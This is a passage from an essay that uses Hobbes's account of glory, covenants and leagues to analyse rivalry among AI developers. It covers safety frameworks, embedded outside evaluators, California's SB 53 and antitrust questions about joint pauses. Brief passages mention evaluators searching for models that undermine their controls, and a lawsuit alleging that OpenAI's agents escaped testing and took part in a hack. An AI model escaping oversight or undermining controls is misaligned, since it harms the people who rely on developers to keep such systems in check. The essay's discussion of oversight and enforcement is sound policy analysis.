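The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for an account in *The Atlantic* of the split. According to 龙's summary of it in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei thought Altman was a two-faced manipulator and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was hungry for power, and he kept a record of times he believed Altman had misled him. This is good evidence of Amodei's opinion of the two men, but much weaker evidence of their motives.

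One of the main stories in Roose's account is that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed in 2017 to auction rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. OpenAI disputes this, saying it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. The Decoder notes that an internal investigation cleared Altman of accusations made when the board dismissed him in 2023.

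Interviewing many people doesn't solve this problem if many of them took sides. Few people admit to acting out of vanity, though they readily see it in a rival. Private documents written at the time of a decision would be better evidence, especially if they showed someone choosing fame over money or safety.

### Records, medals and general intelligence

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. That version came second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and released a different one to the public, which later placed far lower. Arena's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected. A high rank attracts software developers, so the desire for gain is enough to explain what Meta did, even though doing it damaged trust in the company.

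A dispute over the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is harder to explain as a pursuit of gain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a system that solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after asking former medallists to mark the answers. Google DeepMind waited for the official markers and announced on 21 July. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said it had respected a request to wait until independent experts had checked the results and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked.

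Neither company was selling the system it had used, and a two-day lead can't have had much commercial value. The wish to be first, or to be seen behaving better than a rival, explains the argument more easily. But OpenAI lost only some goodwill by announcing early, and it may have hoped the news would help it recruit mathematicians.

That October Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that the model had found existing solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. OpenAI lost credibility and gained nothing, as one would expect from either vainglory or an honest mistake.

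Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even harder to interpret, because the companies have not all accepted one definition. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Such statements impress investors, and for OpenAI they also mattered contractually, because some of Microsoft's rights to its technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so. A company that calls itself first also needs others to agree, much as Hobbes says that a person's worth is a price and that "not the seller, but the buyer determines the price".

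### National dominance

Governments describe AI as a contest. President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July, his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. China's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

These documents also give practical reasons for wanting to lead. The executive order mentions prosperity and national security, and a government that cared only about these goals might still talk about dominance because such talk appeals to voters.

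The race to the Moon is a clearer case of rivalry for national glory. In November 1962 President Kennedy told the head of NASA in a recorded meeting that he was "not that interested in space". He thought only the hope of beating the Soviet Union justified spending so much so quickly. But the motive was partly practical, since American officials expected a victory in space to impress other countries and win their support.

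No comparable record about AI is public. The United States has allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, which is some evidence against a strong desire for first place. A government that cared about being first above everything else would probably have refused, although officials may have thought the H200 was too weak to threaten the American lead.

### Reputation for caution

People can also seek admiration by behaving well. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the desire for praise leads to "laudable actions" that please those whose judgement one values. He thinks acting fairly at one's own expense is honourable because it is a sign of power. He expects duels to stay honourable until people honour those who refuse and shame those who challenge. If researchers, customers and officials admired developers that held back, the desire for glory could slow the race.

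Rivalry for reputation is close to what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top." His evidence is that AI companies become more interested in a responsible practice when they lose recruits to a competitor that has adopted it. But he heads Anthropic, the competitor that gained those recruits, so he has an interest in the claim.

Published safety policies are evidence that others can check. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI published a similar one that December, as did Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. But governments were pressing for these policies too, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them. Companies have been more consistent in publishing policies than in committing to restraint. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to stop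 even if its rivals don't, and OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival does.

Anthropic passed up a chance to be first in 2022. It finished training an early version of Claude that summer but kept it private. Amodei later said this was partly because the company did not want to set off a race. ChatGPT then made OpenAI famous. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic's caution did not delay the race, because news of its chatbot was enough to make Altman hurry. Anthropic may have benefited later from its reputation for safety, but it could not be sure of that when it waited.

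A contest to look safest can also produce contempt, since a company that sells itself as the safer alternative has a reason to make its rivals look unsafe. The public could still benefit, because all the developers can become safer while competing, even though only one can be the safest.

### Why first place is hard to share

Security can satisfy people who fight out of fear, and people who fight for gain may accept a share of what they want. Google, for example, will profit if Anthropic succeeds. But two developers cannot both be first. Luban's University of Chicago dissertation describes how some thinkers hoped to replace pride, which drives people to seek position at one another's expense, with a self-interest that lets both sides gain.

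Paying the loser might not work either. Hobbes observes that when people receive more from an equal than they can hope to repay, they pretend to love him but secretly hate him. A developer or a country that thought itself the winner's equal might resent a share of the profits given as a gift.

Hobbes gives the common power the task of settling rank. In chapter 18, he says there must be "laws of honour, and a public rate of the worth" of those who deserve well of the state, and force to carry out those laws. A government can create many honours, so that people don't all compete for one. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with John Jumper and David Baker, for work on proteins. But praise satisfies people only when they respect whoever gives it, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a rank that the other assigned.

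OpenAI's charter promises that if a safer project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing and help it. 龙 reports that Amodei fought to keep Microsoft from being able to block this when OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment. Such a promise would test how much a developer cares about being first, because keeping it would mean giving up first place. If the developer refused even though the other project was clearly safer and the developer's shareholders would lose nothing, neither fear nor gain would explain the refusal.

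## Whether agreements among developers hold without an enforcer

AI developers have made many promises of restraint, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project, and most set no penalty for breach. Hobbes thought promises without a penalty were weak, but not that they always failed. His account of when they fail is detailed enough to compare with what the developers have done.

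### Hobbes on covenants and leagues

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that in the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant in which one party must act before the other. Suppose two enemies agree to give up their weapons, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". Once a state exists, it can make people keep such covenants.

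Hobbes holds that suspicion excuses someone from an agreement only if it comes from something that happened afterward, such as a new sign that the other party will not perform. A danger that did not stop someone from making the agreement cannot release him from it later.

A bare promise is weaker than a covenant, in which each side gives up something in exchange. If a person says only that he will give something tomorrow, he has not yet given it, and Hobbes does not think his words alone oblige him to.

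In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes considers cases where the other party has already kept its side, or where some power can enforce the covenant. He replies that breaking it may turn out well by luck, but nobody can count on that. People at war need allies to survive, and nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. The Foole can be safe only if others misjudge him, and it is unreasonable to stake his life on that.

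This reply suggests that fear of losing allies can make people keep their word even without a government. Yet Hobbes writes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The two passages are compatible if concern for reputation restrains many people much of the time but is too weak for anyone to rely on for survival.

Chapter 22 applies the doctrine to leagues, which are groups of people or states joined by covenants. Leagues between states are lawful and useful, but they last only until one member has just cause to distrust another. Hobbes thinks leagues among subjects of the same state are unnecessary, because subjects can get their rights from the sovereign. Such leagues are unlawful if their purpose is evil or unknown to the state.

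### Promises to the public

The main promises differ in who made them and how much they ask.

| Promise | Made by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 in the end | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, report models' limits, help people recognise AI-generated content |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, September 2023 | Anthropic | Stop training more capable models if safeguards are not ready |
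| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits |
| OpenAI's revised framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Apply set safeguards to high-risk models, with a right to adjust them if a rival does not |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's |
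| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator |

None of these texts contains a penalty for breaking it. They are also not covenants between developers in Hobbes's sense, because the companies addressed them to governments or the public, and no company gave up anything in exchange for a rival's promise. A developer that kept its word might lose ground to rivals that had not promised to hold back in return.

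In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on their 2023 commitments, using only public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting unreleased model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

Fear of rivals does not explain these results well. OpenAI faced as much competition as anyone and scored highest. A company afraid of its rivals would guard its model weights carefully, but it might not want to disclose details that could help thieves, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Many commitments were also vague enough that a company could do very little and still claim to have kept them.

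The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which makes compliance easier to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta met it. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published it in August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and reported on the model's safety only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no company was fined.

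Competition may well explain why Google released the model before the report was ready, since the model was then the best available. xAI's missed date seems to reflect low priority more than fear of competitors, because writing a framework takes a few people a few weeks and gives competitors no advantage.

### Promises that allow for rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets conditions for relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's high-risk release. The company must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

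The clause follows chapter 14 closely, because only a new act by someone else can release OpenAI from its requirements. OpenAI clearly wrote it out of fear of rivals. But OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met, just as each person in the state of nature judges his own danger. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause, so there is no evidence yet of how strictly the company would read it.

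Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It would now hold back on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

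Fear of rivals explains this revision better than it explains the others. Anthropic gave it as the reason, and the new condition fits, since a company with a large lead has little to fear from stopping. A wish for profit would also explain the change. A company that wanted only profit might have kept the exception for a large lead because it sounded responsible and was unlikely to apply.

Hobbes would not have accepted the excuse easily. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it could not later be released because of a danger that was known then. The company could answer that circumstances had changed, because AI was advancing faster and neither its rivals nor Congress had followed its example as it had hoped. But no rival had promised Anthropic to pause, so the company could cite only disappointed hopes, which are weaker grounds than a rival's breach.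 Because no rival had made such a promise, none could complain when Anthropic changed its mind.

All these frameworks share a weakness that Hobbes describes in chapter 26. He argues that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can release himself from them: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A developer that writes its own limits, judges whether it has reached them and can rewrite them at any time is in much the same position.

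### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The pledges are the closest thing on record to an exchange of matching commitments, and they let outsiders compare what each company did afterwards.

The evaluator Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on decisions. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies then sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

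Anthropic was the first to carry out its side of the agreement. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

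Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first evaluator Anthropic named, but the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

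In the autumn, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his description, and the public evidence does not settle who is right.

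OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they are looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.
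- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This access is real but falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects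 the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord, which asks for less.

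By December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had partly kept its own. Fear of rivals can explain why both wanted control over publication, since a report might help a competitor. It doesn't easily explain why Anthropic kept its promise more fully, because Anthropic had the same secrets to protect from the same competitors. OpenAI may have worried more about the law. California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the programme, and anything an employee tells an outsider could become evidence in court. This is a guess about motive, but if it is right, OpenAI was cautious because it feared the state, which is the sovereign in Hobbes's terms.

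Anthropic's experience counts slightly against Hobbes's warning in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* about performing first. Anthropic went first and did not suffer when its rival did less. But a developer can safely go first in small things, and letting in six evaluators burdens a company far less than stopping its work.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September followed the pattern of July 2023, when President Biden hosted the first seven companies at the White House and endorsed commitments that remained voluntary. Trump approved of the new text but did not make it legally binding either. He called it morally binding and, as CNBC reports, praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing". In Hobbes's terms, the sovereign both times witnessed his subjects' promise but did not commit to enforcing it.

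The companies gave up little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more, and the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the accord, which is some evidence of compliance. Two months is too short to judge whether Meta, Nvidia or xAI have complied. No signatory has openly withdrawn, so the accord provides no example of a developer breaking an agreement for fear of its rivals.

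### Reputation and inspection

Even if no authority enforces a promise, a developer may keep it to protect its reputation. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes names two motives that can strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thinks such pride is too rare to count on.

Anthropic's pause pledge, its best-known promise, is a fair test of the first motive. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and drew plenty of criticism, but in November it raised $81 billion from the public. Investors evidently did not shun it as the Foole's allies would shun him, perhaps because the pledge was not meant to protect them. An investor might even prefer a company that will not stop. Anthropic also announced the change openly, whereas people shun the Foole because he cheats those who trusted him.

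Reputational damage punishes a breach best when the people who can penalize the developer relied on its promise and can see that it broke it. AI developers depend on a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so a company that broke an agreement could lose staff. But a company that expects one decisive victory will not need allies afterwards, so Hobbes's reply to the Foole, that people who break agreements lose the allies they need, does not apply to it.

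Inspection would help others see breaches of an agreement. METR now has staff or projects inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so in principle it could tell each company that the other was complying without revealing any secrets.

The present terms do not allow this. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so it could not rule out another run elsewhere in the company. Both developers choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement, and many evaluators depend on the industry for money or access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a way to pay for the work.

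An evaluator's report also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. It may be enough to reassure moderates, but if one developer is a dominator, the others learn from the report only that they are losing.

### When a published promise becomes law

California can penalize AI developers for breaking safety commitments they wrote themselves. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company departs from its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

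SB 53 therefore adds limited enforcement to promises that had none. OpenAI's framework was voluntary in April 2025, and nine months later breaking it could be an offence. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company has to keep its promise until it openly changes it, which binds it more than a promise to itself would, but much less than an obligation to a rival.

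This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise less, because each promise in a framework adds a way to break the law. A cautious lawyer will advise keeping the framework short and vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said the wording at issue was ambiguous. In September the group complained that OpenAI had promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both complaints are accusations by an outside group, not findings by the state.

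The penalty is also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, so a $1 million fine would equal about 14 minutes of that spending. If breaking a framework gave a developer a week's advantage over a rival, the fine alone would not deter it, although the publicity and the risk of further lawsuits might.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to toughen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. A developer that expects to follow strict rules anyway gains when its rivals must follow them too.

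Older laws may reach further than SB 53. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

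California calls such assurances deceptive, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, Bonk reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

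If the state wins on this point, a developer's public statements about safety will be enforceable to some extent even when no AI law mentions them. A company could still decline to promise anything, but once it had told customers that it took a precaution, it would risk legal action if it skipped that precaution to stay ahead of a rival.

### The suit over an alleged slowdown agreement

Developers who wanted a firmer arrangement could sign a contract to slow down, with inspections and damages for breach. Nobody would enforce such a contract in the state of nature, while a court in the United States might punish the companies for making it, because agreements among competitors to slow down can violate antitrust law.

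On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying customers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so gave customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the agreement mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite the employees' July statement.

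The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves on the pace. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its dispute to arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the subscribers opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the suit. That ruling concerns which companies must defend the suit together, and does not settle whether they made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

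The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. Rivals can lawfully act alike if each decides for itself. The pauses of 2026 came at different times, and most followed incidents at the company that paused. Altman's reply to Amodei helps the subscribers a little, because he wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. But he was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, which is very different from agreeing on a speed.

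### Whether a joint pause would be lawful

A real agreement to pause would face more legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, starts from section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. A standard example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, which a joint pause looks much like.

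The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. Felstead compares three versions of the idea:

| Design | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
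| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which orders the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court could condemn it automatically |

Hobbes would want a covenant to include a firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and a penalty for defecting. Felstead points out that these same features would prove an illegal agreement existed. Developers can lower their legal risk by weakening the pact, but then they have less reason to trust it.

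Even a court that weighed an agreement's benefits and harms might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks AI might be different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by states even if federal officials approved the agreement.

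He proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC explain when they would judge a safety pause on its merits. The cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei has asked for a narrower measure, a government waiver for certain safety conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, quoted by Huamani, said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

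Hawley's suspicion is well founded, because companies allowed to agree on how slowly to improve their products could also agree to keep prices high and newcomers out. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would stop companies from using a safety agreement as cover for ordinary collusion.

### What the law does to the comparison

Hobbes's treatment of leagues describes this situation better than his state of nature does. OpenAI and Anthropic are subjects of the same state, which could order both to slow down, so in principle they do not need a private pact. The state also has reason to distrust a league of its richest subjects if it has not examined the league's purpose. A waiver would make that purpose known to the state and make the league lawful.

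In the state of nature, promises fail because nobody can enforce them. For American AI developers, part of the difficulty is that a court might find their agreement illegal under antitrust law. Some of the distrust that looks Hobbesian therefore comes from government, which could remove it by changing a rule. The law still leaves room for a company to act alone. With little antitrust risk, it can pause, publish its limits, admit inspectors and invite others to follow. OpenAI, for example, could let assessors read its internal messages without any waiver, but its pilot programme does not allow this.

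Hobbes's doctrine of the void covenant still applies between countries. The Sherman Act does not prevent the American and Chinese governments from making a treaty, but no court could make either keep it. The treaty would last, in Hobbes's words, only as long as "there ariseth no just cause of distrust".

### A promise under pressure

Most of the promises AI developers have made so far are poor evidence about whether agreements hold without an enforcer, because they were vague, easy to keep or easy to rewrite. A better test would need a promise with a specific date or limit that required a sacrifice to keep. A rival would also have to move clearly ahead while the promise was in force, and an outsider would have to be able to check what the developer did.

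Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones comes close to testing whether developers keep agreements without an enforcer. METR's staff inside the company may be able to confirm whether it waits. Suppose OpenAI released a much better model on the second day. If Anthropic still waited the remaining 12 days, it would have kept its word under pressure. If it started early and cited OpenAI's release, it would have acted as Hobbes would predict. One case would not prove much either way, but Anthropic will probably face the choice again with each new frontier model.

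The result would also depend on what the law required. If the 14-day wait were in Anthropic's published framework, SB 53 would apply, and keeping it might show only that the company feared enforcement by California. Investigators could compare promises inside the frameworks with equally burdensome ones outside them. If developers kept both kinds while rivals pulled ahead, reputation or conscience would be partly filling the role Hobbes gave to an enforcer. Hobbes would be right that promises without an enforcer are mere words if developers kept only those a court could enforce, and their behavior would show that they live under a common power.
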